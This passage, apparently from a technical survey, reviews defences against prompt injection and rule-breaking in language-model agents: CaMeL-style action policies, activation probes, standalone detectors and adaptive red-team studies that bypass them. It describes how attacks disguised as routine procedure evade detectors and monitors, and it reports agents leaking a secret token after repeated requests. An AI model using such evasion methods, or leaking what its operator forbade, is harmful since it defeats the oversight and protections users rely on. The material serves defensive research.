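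For those rules, a developer might use a guard as capable as the model itself. Marinov and Fitzgerald give three reasons why the lecture set this case aside: one could use such a guard in place of the untrusted model, someone would still have to make sure the guard was safe, and the theorem doesn't cover guards this strong. The first two reasons are about trust, and they make sense when the model itself is the threat but are weaker when the threat is a hostile user. A bank, for example, may be content with how its model treats honest customers and want a second copy only to check for trickery. The tests of GPT-4 as a judge showed that a second copy can catch many of the first one's violations.

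A guard as capable as the model also costs about as much to run, but a developer can save money by running it only when a cheaper classifier flags a possible attack.

### Rules about actions

Many rules for AI agents concern actions, such as sending email, moving money or deleting files. To act, an agent sends a request to ordinary software that runs the tool, and that software can reject the request. A fixed policy can therefore block a forbidden action without any detector, even if an attacker has completely deceived the model.

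The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it handles a request to look up Bob's address in the user's latest email and remind Bob of a meeting the next day:

1. A *privileged* model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
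2. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address. The privileged model never sees the email, so instructions hidden in it can't change the program.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter labels it as untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and either allows or denies the call. In this example, it allows an email only to a trusted recipient. For any other address, the system can ask the user for approval.

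The labels are necessary because separating the two models isn't enough. Willison proposed that separation in 2023, and the DeepMind researchers found a gap in it. An attacker can't add a step to the program but can cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong address, so that a correct program sends a private document to the attacker. CaMeL's policy blocks this based on where the address came from, without having to determine whether the email contains an attack.

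*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also uses nearly three times as many tokens. The proof covers only what the policy covers, and someone has to write and maintain that policy. If the system asks for approval too often, users may start to approve everything.

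A policy that only allows or denies calls is much like the halting monitors that Schneider studied, and can't make an agent do something it has left out. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Its extension of CaMeL builds a simplified representation of every path the program could take and checks, before the program runs, that each path includes the required step. Schneider's monitors can't do this because they can't see future steps, whereas CaMeL has the whole plan in advance. If a path lacks the step, the system sends that path back to the privileged model with a request for a better plan. Rejecting a plan doesn't resolve any tickets, so a rule that requires an action still depends on a model that can write a good plan.

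### How well have fixed policies been tested?

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL with six similar designs and warns that most of the impressive results come from static tests. Detectors and specially trained models also did well in static tests before adaptive attacks broke most of those tested.

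Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that develops security tools for agents, then ran a small adaptive test on Progent. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Software applies the list mechanically, but a language model writes it and can extend it during a task. The attack targeted that model by presenting the malicious action as a routine, authorised step. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

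| Application | Attack success, no defence | With Progent, standard attack | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, no defence → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

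The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one on average. This may be because it was weak. Its milder wording was meant to deceive the policy-writing model, but probably also made the agent less likely to obey. The defence needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. It also halved the number of email and calendar tasks completed, although none of the attacks on those tasks would have worked without it. Narisetty and colleagues regard the result as a single preliminary data point. They didn't try an attack that reaches its goal using only permitted actions, which is the obvious way to get past a fixed policy.

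### Rules that a policy on actions can't enforce

Fixed policies work best when the user is the victim. CaMeL trusts the user's request, builds the program from it, and may ask the user to approve a doubtful step. If the user is the attacker, neither trusting the request nor asking for approval helps. Only limits the developer sets for every user, such as a maximum refund, still apply. Even an honest user can undermine the labels by pasting in text from a hostile web page, because the system treats that text as the user's own words.

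Some tasks require untrusted text to determine what the assistant does. An assistant that must add every emailed meeting request to the calendar has to let the senders influence the calendar. The usual solution is to ask the user each time, which again leads to careless approvals. Information can also leak through permitted behaviour. The CaMeL paper showed that an attacker could learn something about private data from whether the program stopped with an error.

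The largest gap in tool policies is conversational rules, which a reply can break without any tool call. A tool policy can't keep a shoe shop's assistant on topic, prevent a misleading summary or stop a model from revealing a password that is already in its prompt. The developer can move the password and the secret into a tool that releases the secret only when it receives the right password. A deceived model then can't give the secret to anyone who lacks the password, but it can still fail to call the tool for a customer who enters the right one. Software can also block every payment that the company hasn't authorised, but the assistant can still promise a customer a refund, as Air Canada's chatbot did.

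## Can rule-breaking be read from a model's internal activity?

Running a guard as capable as the model takes a lot of computation, and a probe avoids most of it by reusing numbers the model has already computed. Probes are also the most direct test of the 2023 conjecture that the goal of breaking a rule may be detectable in the model's internal activity.

### Activations and linear probes

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes it on to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

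$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant that raises or lowers the chance of an alarm on every token. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with $w=(1.5,\,0.5,\,-2)$ and $b=-1$. For a token with activations $(2,\,-1,\,0.5)$, the total is $3-0.5-1-1=0.5$, and the probability is 62%. For a token with activations $(-1,\,1,\,0.5)$, the total is $-3$, and the probability is 5%.

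The weights come from labelled examples. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline method, which fits a logistic regression to the activations of one layer. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged.

The hope that a probe could find a rule-breaking goal comes from representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. They compared a model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest and instructions to lie, and found directions in the activations that corresponded to concepts such as honesty. Pushing the activations along such a direction changed the model's behaviour. Mu and colleagues cite this work as the basis for their conjecture, since the intention to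 reveal a key may also correspond to a direction.

A probe that predicts its labels well shows only that the activations contain something correlated with the labels. If every harmful example in the training data mentions explosives, the probe may just learn to recognise explosives.

### Training a probe to score each token

To stop a harmful reply midway, a probe has to give a score after every token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained such a probe at Anthropic to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but their labels applied to whole exchanges. If two conversations opened with the same innocent chemistry question and only one later turned to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful.

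Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. If $z_t$ is the probe's total at token $t$, before conversion to a probability, the token's weight is proportional to $e^{z_t}$. A token with a total of 2 counts about 148 times as much as one with a total of −3. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore hardly affects training. Training also heavily penalizes even a single high-scoring token in a harmless exchange, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to block the rest of a reply.

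They also averaged the totals over a sliding window of 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens have a total of −3 and one stray token has a total of 9. The stray token alone would give a probability above 99.9%, but the average over the window is −2.25, which gives a probability of 10% and raises no alarm. If all 16 tokens had a total of 2, the probability would be 88%. Averaging therefore removes isolated spikes but keeps sustained signals, which helps because harmful content usually continues for more than a few tokens. In use, the probe replaces the window with a running average in which older tokens gradually count for less, so it only needs to store one number.

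The probe takes very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on a fixed set of about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. This almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. But the probe flagged more innocent scientific requests than the classifier did, an early sign that it partly detects the subject of a conversation.

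### Probes for Gemini and for coding agents

Google DeepMind has deployed probes that look for cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the tests behind them, in which the probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on users' prompts but not on its replies. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the same prompts.

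| Classifier | False alarms, short coding requests | False alarms, very long prompts | Missed, very long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, attacks rewritten as narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the whole prompt | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
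| Non-linear probe, highest average over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The length of the averaging window matters a lot. The long prompts were mostly computer code, with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. If a harmful request of 50 tokens scored 10 per token and every other token scored −3, the average over the whole prompt would still be about −3. Taking the highest running average solves this but gives innocent text many more chances to trigger an alarm. The probe that used this method also flagged 75% of innocent multi-turn conversations about security.

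DeepMind selected the non-linear probe for further tests. It passes the activations through a small neural network and learns which tokens in each window to weight most heavily. Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier, and their overall error rates are similar. Sending Gemini only the 8% of prompts with uncertain probe scores reduced the error rate below that of either classifier alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. But the probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as narratives, and Gemini missed 21%.

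Rule-breaking is harder to detect in AI agents because a single session may contain hours of legitimate work and one harmful step. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model. They divided each session into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and had a language model label over a million chunks. The probe carries a memory from token to token, so its score can depend on earlier messages.

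At a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in new sessions. Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. The probe wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in the main test, which included a lot of security work, and 0.56% in a separate collection of ordinary coding sessions. It largely lost its advantage on single requests outside a longer session, where it detected 79% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless ones. Kimi K3 detected 75% and wrongly flagged 2.9%.

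Alfano and colleagues then replayed attacks that an automated attacker had developed against Beam. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted only the attacks that the probe had not flagged by the end of the reply. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 forbidden behaviours. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this was a static test.

### Subject matter, attack style or a broken rule?

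Good results like these could come from detecting a dangerous subject, a suspicious style of request or the breaking of a rule. The difference hardly matters to a company that wants to keep all talk of nerve agents out of its service. But Mu and colleagues point out that the violations in RuLES need not be harmful. A probe that detects dangerous chemistry would miss a bank's assistant printing an access code.

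Some evidence suggests that probes respond to subject matter. DeepMind's non-linear probe flagged 6.7% of innocent security questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. Probes aren't alone in this, since Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of the same security questions. Detectors also vary greatly in how much they rely on alarming words. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three published activation-based detectors on innocent prompts with alarming words, such as a request for a bomb-shaped cake. HSF flagged 32% of them, compared with 5% of ordinary prompts, while HiddenDetect and SaP flagged only 6% and 3%.

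Other detectors may respond mainly to style. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), Kadali and Papalexakis compared the activations of eight open models on jailbreak and harmless prompts. A simple classifier separated the two kinds well in every model, often from the early layers onwards. Most of the jailbreaks told the model to adopt a persona, ignore its safety rules or play a role, and none came from an automatic search.

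Kadali and Papalexakis conclude that adversarial intent leaves a stable trace inside models. But three of the eight models they studied were base models, which had no safety training and therefore no learned prohibitions to break. If jailbreak prompts stand out even in those models, the classifier may only have detected what such prompts look like. The trace can still help block attacks. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, skipping the layers with the strongest signal blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 harmless prompts unaffected.

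### A test with a secret token

Few tests involve an output that is harmless in itself but forbidden by a rule. Raghav's *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes one that closely resembles the Encryption scenario in RuLES. An AI agent holds a secret, such as an access token for a software system, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret over as many as 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times and then gives in.

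Raghav applied a linear probe to the activations at the last token of the input, before the agent wrote each output. He measured how often the probe gave a higher score to an output that leaked the secret than to a harmless one from the same scenario and round. This measure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, it was 0.98. With a threshold set to flag 5% of benign outputs, the probe caught 82% of the leaks. When Raghav trained the probe on five kinds of secret and tested it on a sixth, the AUROC was 0.96, although all six scenarios used the same task template.

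Raghav's result supports the conjecture more directly than any result about weapons or hacking. An earlier readout of Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity predicted whether the model would follow the system or the user on matters such as formatting, and Raghav's result suggests that such a readout can also predict an imminent leak. *The Model's Tell* (2026) cites similar evidence from Dong and colleagues (2025), who used a model's activations before it wrote anything to predict the risk that it would leak its system prompt.

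But Raghav's probe also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed. It detected upcoming disclosures more than rule-breaking. This doesn't matter in the Encryption scenario, but in Authentication, such a probe would tend to block the secret even for a user with the right password. A developer could combine the probe with a program that checks the password, but then the program would determine whether the disclosure was permitted.

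The probe also gave little early warning, as it was only moderately accurate at predicting a leak in the current or next round and poor at predicting whether the agent would ever give in. False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. The test conversations with a persistent second agent contained about 20 scored outputs each. If each output had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of harmless conversations of that length would trigger at least one. Raghav found that stopping the agent at any alarm would halt most harmless conversations, and that having a text monitor check the alarms didn't solve the problem.

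A string search would have caught all of these leaks, since Raghav counted only exact copies of the secret. A probe's advantage would be detecting a secret that the model is about to translate or encode. Raghav didn't test this, but cites Revankar and colleagues (2026), who found that encoded secrets can get past an output filter and still be read from the model's activations.

A new rule may also require a new probe. The probes from Anthropic, DeepMind and Reflection AI each enforce a fixed policy that their makers encoded in the training labels. A shop that changes its refund policy can give a guard model the new text, but it would have to label examples and retrain such a probe. Alfano and colleagues plan to develop probes that accept a written description of what to detect.

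### Do activations contain more than the text?

One argument for probes is that they provide a signal that outside classifiers lack. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining their probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the classifier with a smaller language model. The probe's scores on the attacks also correlated less with the classifier's scores than the smaller model's did, so the probe tended to make different mistakes. They chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which favours the combinations, but equal weights worked almost as well.

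Different mistakes don't necessarily mean that the probe had information missing from the text. Raghav compared a probe with a word-counting text classifier trained on the same labelled examples. The classifier's AUROC was 0.96 and the probe's was 0.98, while a commercial monitor without that training scored 0.75. Most of the probe's advantage over the commercial monitor therefore came from training on the labels. The same could be true of Reflection AI's probe, since Kimi K3 hadn't been trained on that probe's labelled sessions either.

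Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, isolated how much the original model's activations help a monitor. In one task, a model judged whether someone had behaved badly after the user hinted at an answer. In another, it decided whether to accept a software change, and the data contained a hidden instruction to accept. The second task is a simple case of task drift, in which a model leaves its assigned task to follow an instruction in its data. The monitor had to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint or the hidden instruction.

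Oldfield and colleagues trained some monitors on the activations that produced the answer, and others on activations from the same model after it reread the conversation in a paraphrase, as a transcript inside a single message, or under a different system prompt. The second group of monitors could use the model's understanding of the text but not the computation that led to its decision.

For Qwen3-14B on the hint task, the AUROC was 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with the transcript and 0.88 with the paraphrase. The original activations were consistently best across the four models, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014. They often helped more when paraphrasing the question changed the model's answer without the hint. In those cases, the meaning of the text isn't enough to predict what the model will do, so a record of its computation is more useful.

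A probe can therefore improve a system even if most of its information is also in the text. It takes almost no extra computation, and its errors differ from those of a language model. OpenAI reports that in Tillman and Mossing's study, asking a model a question about a text and then probing its activations worked better than either method alone, although asking the question takes extra computation.

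### Probes under adaptive attack

The results so far come mostly from attacks that weren't designed to deceive the probe. Zhang and colleagues also tested the three activation-based detectors against attacks adapted to each of them. On Llama 2, HiddenDetect caught 83% of ordinary automated attacks but only 4% of adapted ones, and SaP fell from 73% to zero. HSF fell less, from 38% to 28%, but it was already weak against ordinary attacks. On Vicuna, another open model, all three missed nearly all adapted attacks.

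The attackers in this test had full access to the model and the detector. Users of a commercial chatbot normally lack that access, which provides some protection, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks on image detectors often worked even when developed on a copy. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Zhang and colleagues propose a detector that tracks how a prompt's position relative to known innocent and harmful prompts changes from layer to layer. Against the strongest attack they designed to evade it, the detector caught 76% of attempts on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, far more than the other detectors caught. But they tested it against their own attack, and a better one might succeed much more often, as happened with the image detector based on randomised copies.

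## How well do detectors of prompt attacks work when the attacker adapts?

A company that uses a model through an API usually can't run a probe on it but can add a stand-alone detector. This is a separate program that reads text on its way to the model and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Many of these detectors stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. In October 2025, researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence got past all six detectors they tried.

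### How stand-alone detectors work

The detectors that need the least computing power are small classifiers that developers train on a mixture of innocent prompts and known attacks. Examples include PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and a detector from Protect AI. They build on BERT, an older kind of language model that analyses text but doesn't write replies. One version of PromptGuard has only 86 million parameters. The classifier scores a piece of text, such as a user's message or an email that an agent has fetched, and the system blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. Google sells a similar service, Model Armor, but keeps its design secret.

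A developer can also ask a general language model whether a prompt is an attack. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) tested small open models this way on 5,000 attacks that contestants had written for an email challenge, and on 330 innocent prompts that contained words typical of attacks. Gemma 3 12B caught 96% of the attacks but flagged 42% of the innocent prompts. Phi-4-mini flagged only 1% of the innocent prompts but caught only 17% of the attacks. In another version, one model argued that the prompt was innocent, a second argued that it was an attack, and a third gave the verdict. With Gemma, this version flagged fewer innocent prompts (26%) but also caught fewer attacks (74%). Wu and Maslowski acknowledge that these tests were static.

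Yin, Chen and colleagues' *DoubtProbe* (2026) uses a more elaborate judge, which compares a request with a reconstruction of it. One component converts the request into a structured summary, another rebuilds the request from the summary alone, and a third looks for differences. If an attacker has scattered a harmful goal across a piece of code, part of the goal tends to get lost in the reconstruction, and the system treats the mismatch as evidence of an attack. A plainly worded harmful request survives the reconstruction, so a separate component also judges the original prompt. The attack success rate fell from 15.2% to 0.1% on a fixed set of attacks disguised as code, and from 29.3% to 10.0% on a more varied set. The system flagged about 2% of innocent requests.

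Other detectors test what a piece of text does to a model. The detector in Liu, Jia and colleagues' *DataSentinel* (2025) gives a separate language model a hidden task, which is to repeat a secret key of seven random characters and ignore the text that follows. It then adds the text under suspicion. If that text contains an instruction that takes over the model, the model usually fails to repeat the key. With $g$ as the detection model, $s_k$ as the instruction containing the key $k$, and $x$ as the text, the detector blocks $x$ when

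$$k \notin g(s_k \,\|\, x),$$

where $\|$ means that one text follows the other.

This check works best if the detection model is easy to hijack, so Liu and colleagues trained it to be more vulnerable than an ordinary model. They alternated between searching for injected instructions that would get past the current detection model and training it to leave out the key when it read them, while still repeating the key after innocent text. In their tests, the detector flagged almost no innocent text and missed at most 7% of the inputs from any existing attack. They report that it also did well against three adaptive attacks, except when the attacker wanted the application to do its usual task but get the answer wrong, such as labelling spam as normal mail. In that case, the text may not need to contain a new instruction, which makes the attack harder to detect.

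For agents that use tools, *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two runs of the same model. In the normal run, the model receives the user's task and everything the tools have returned so far. In the comparison run, it receives the same tool outputs, but with a neutral task, such as summarising them, in place of the user's. If the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the tool outputs, not the user, probably prompted it.

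To compare two tool calls $c$ and $h$, MELON converts each into a list of numbers, $\phi(c)$ and $\phi(h)$, that represents its meaning. It then calculates their cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(c,h)=\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{|\phi(c)|\,|\phi(h)|},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. MELON raises an alarm if any call in the normal run is similar enough to any call so far in the comparison run. It keeps the earlier calls because the agent may finish part of the user's task before it turns to the attacker's. A suspicious call that occurs only in the comparison run doesn't raise an alarm, since the attack has then failed to influence the real task. Combined with a defence that adds text to the prompt, MELON reduced the success rate of known attacks on GPT-4o to 0.32%.

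### An adaptive test of 12 defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Six were detectors (Protect AI's classifier, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor, DataSentinel and MELON), three changed the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO), and three changed the model's training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign). Most of the defences' original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

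Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack:

- *Gradient-based attacks* use the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to change.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains an attacker model by rewarding it for attempts that come closer to success.
- *Search-based attacks* have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts.
- *Human red-teaming* relies on people who try to break the system by hand.

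All four families of attack follow the same loop, in which the attacker proposes inputs, scores the results, selects the best and updates its approach. Nasr and colleagues tried only the families they thought most likely to work against each defence. They used reinforcement learning against DataSentinel, and search and human attackers against the other detectors.

The study distinguishes between attackers who have the model's parameters, those who see only its outputs with their probabilities, and those who see only the final text. After each attempt against a classifier, the search-based attack also received the classifier's verdict and confidence score. The attacker model trained by reinforcement learning received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence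 worked at all, not how much computation it would take to break.

The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text that the system inserted into a tool's output, and could then watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know whether a defence was active. In each challenge, at least one participant succeeded.

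The table shows the results of the search-based attack on agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks come from AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test CaMeL. The static column gives the success rate of a fixed attack included in the benchmark.

| Detector | Tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
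| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard resisted the adaptive attack best, but it nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. PromptGuard hardly affected ordinary work, but it gave little protection even against the fixed attack. Most successful attacks needed only a few dozen attempts, although the search could make up to 800.

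The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even with no detector, so a developer who relied on that test could have added any detector and reported an attack success rate of zero. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini alone, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard.

To beat DataSentinel, the attacker had to make the application's model do a different task while the detection model still repeated its key. Nasr and colleagues used two tasks, recognising spam and judging whether a text was positive or negative, and made the model do one when the application had asked for the other. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defence, and the detector missed the attack every time. The attacker did badly at first but improved suddenly after a few rounds of training. An evaluator who stopped early would have reported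 that the defence worked. The same could have happened with one of the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the search-based attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. The attacks worked because the malicious tool call appeared in the normal run but not in the comparison run.

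The attackers succeeded more than 95% of the time against each of the other six defences, including MetaSecAlign, against which static attacks had succeeded 2% of the time.

### Why the detectors failed

Many of the successful inputs presented the attacker's request as company procedure or as a routine step needed to finish the user's task. Real emails and calendar entries often contain such instructions, so a classifier that sees only the text has little basis for distinguishing the attacks. Lowering its threshold would catch more of them but also flag more innocent messages, and Protect AI's detector and PIGuard already interrupted a large share of legitimate work.

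A message asking an assistant to forward an invoice to an accountant may be what one user wants and an attack on another. To tell which it is, a detector has to know what the user asked for. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that detectors instead check whether a text resembles a known injection. An attacker can reword the text while keeping the same goal.

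DataSentinel and MELON depend less on wording, but both test the model on an artificial task and assume that malicious text will affect it much as it affects the real task. The attackers found text that took over the real task without visibly affecting the artificial one. This weakness is hard to remove because the artificial task must differ from the real one for the comparison to reveal anything.

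Nasr and colleagues report that combining detectors did not help either. Their attacks got past several at once, much as earlier attacks on image classifiers fooled both the classifier and its detector.

### How far these results apply

The automated attackers had advantages that a real one might lack, such as seeing the detector's confidence score, which they could use to judge whether a failed attempt was close to succeeding. Few companies would show users this score. But participants in the competition beat every challenge without it. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

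An attacker who beats a challenge once may not be able to beat it reliably. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON, so MELON may have made the attack much harder even though someone eventually succeeded. With GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, however, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON, rising from 1.9% to 2.4%. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more than twice as often with PromptGuard as without it. A detector is unlikely to help attackers, so differences in the participants' skill or practice probably explain some of these results.

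The figures don't rank all 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues generally followed each defence's original evaluation and so used different benchmarks. The AgentDojo test used just 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task, whether or not it finished the user's. They left out CaMeL and similar systems, which plan before they read any untrusted data, because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

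Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and can block unsophisticated attacks. A detector may help a shop whose customers try copied jailbreaks on its assistant. The study gives much less support for relying on a detector alone to protect a secret from a determined attacker.

### A later defence tested with adaptive attacks

He and colleagues retested four of the same detectors in June 2026, along with their own defence, RETA. RETA trains the agent itself to compare each planned action with the user's request. Before every tool call, the agent must identify any content meant to divert it and explain why the call follows from the user's task alone.

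The training has two stages. In the first, an attacker model writes injections against an unprotected copy of the agent. It earns a reward for success and another for variety, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever works. In an earlier trial, He and colleagues had trained a defender on attacks that came mostly from two templates, and an unfamiliar family of attacks then succeeded more often than before (30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%). For RETA, a language model therefore judges how well previously seen strategies explain each new injection, on a scale $s$ from 1 to 5. The reward for variety is

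$$1-\frac{s-1}{4},$$

so an injection that repeats a familiar strategy earns 0 and a completely new one earns 1. In the second stage, the agent trains on the successful injections. It earns rewards for not carrying out the attacker's task, for completing the user's task and for sound reasoning.

The table gives average attack success rates on AgentDojo for two small open models. The static test used 420 cases and five families of fixed attacks that RETA hadn't trained on. The adaptive test used six attack methods on 40 cases.

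| Defence | Static, Qwen3-4B | Adaptive, Qwen3-4B | Adaptive, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 13.8% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 18.8% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 16.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 14.6% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.8% |

PIGuard blocked nine in ten of the successful static attacks on Qwen but gave no measurable protection against adaptive ones. The static and adaptive results aren't directly comparable, because He and colleagues chose the 40 adaptive cases from those where the unprotected model was vulnerable. But among the adaptive results, only MELON on Qwen was clearly better than no detector.

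RETA's result is much better, and its training only slightly reduced the share of tasks Qwen completed without an attack, from 61.9% to 60.8%. Both parts of the method seem to matter. Against the search-based attack, the full method failed in 7.5% of cases, compared with 17.5% for a version trained on the varied attacks and 50% for a version trained only on fixed attacks.

These rates come from small samples, however. The 2.9% is 7 successes in 240 attempts (six attacks on each of 40 cases), and the 7.5% is 3 in 40. He and colleagues' tests included no human attackers, and their attacks were probably weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. MetaSecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues broke in 96% of cases, failed in only 12.5% and 5.0% of He and colleagues' adaptive tests on the two models. The models and tasks differed, so this doesn't prove that the attacks were weaker, but a stronger attacker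 might well do better against RETA too.

In several of RETA's failures, the agent correctly described the injected instruction as untrusted and then carried it out anyway, since nothing forced it to act on what it had detected. In other failures, the agent rejected information it needed for the user's task, such as a detail in a document it was supposed to use.

Like CaMeL, RETA trusts the user's request, so it offers no protection when the request itself is the attack.

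### Recent results for deployed models

Developers now publish adaptive tests of their own models. The table lists some of the main results since late 2025. All of them concern indirect prompt injection, except for the direct attacks in the OpenAI row.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Browser, adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% of attempts without safeguards, 1.4% with new ones |
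| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Computer use, adaptive, within 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser, adaptive, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Attacks from a trained attacker model | 0.05% direct, 3.77% indirect |

The Claude tests with and without safeguards come closest to measuring how much added protection helps. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used an attacker that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. The safeguards from the first version of its browser extension reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, but the new ones reduced it to 1.4%. Added protection can therefore make a large difference even against repeated attempts, although an attacker limited to known techniques may miss new ones.

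VentureBeat reports the less encouraging figures for Opus 4.6 from its system card. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so a result from one kind of product is a poor guide to another. The computer-use percentages would fit a test with as few as 14 scenarios. If the test was that small, the safeguards changed the outcome of three scenarios.

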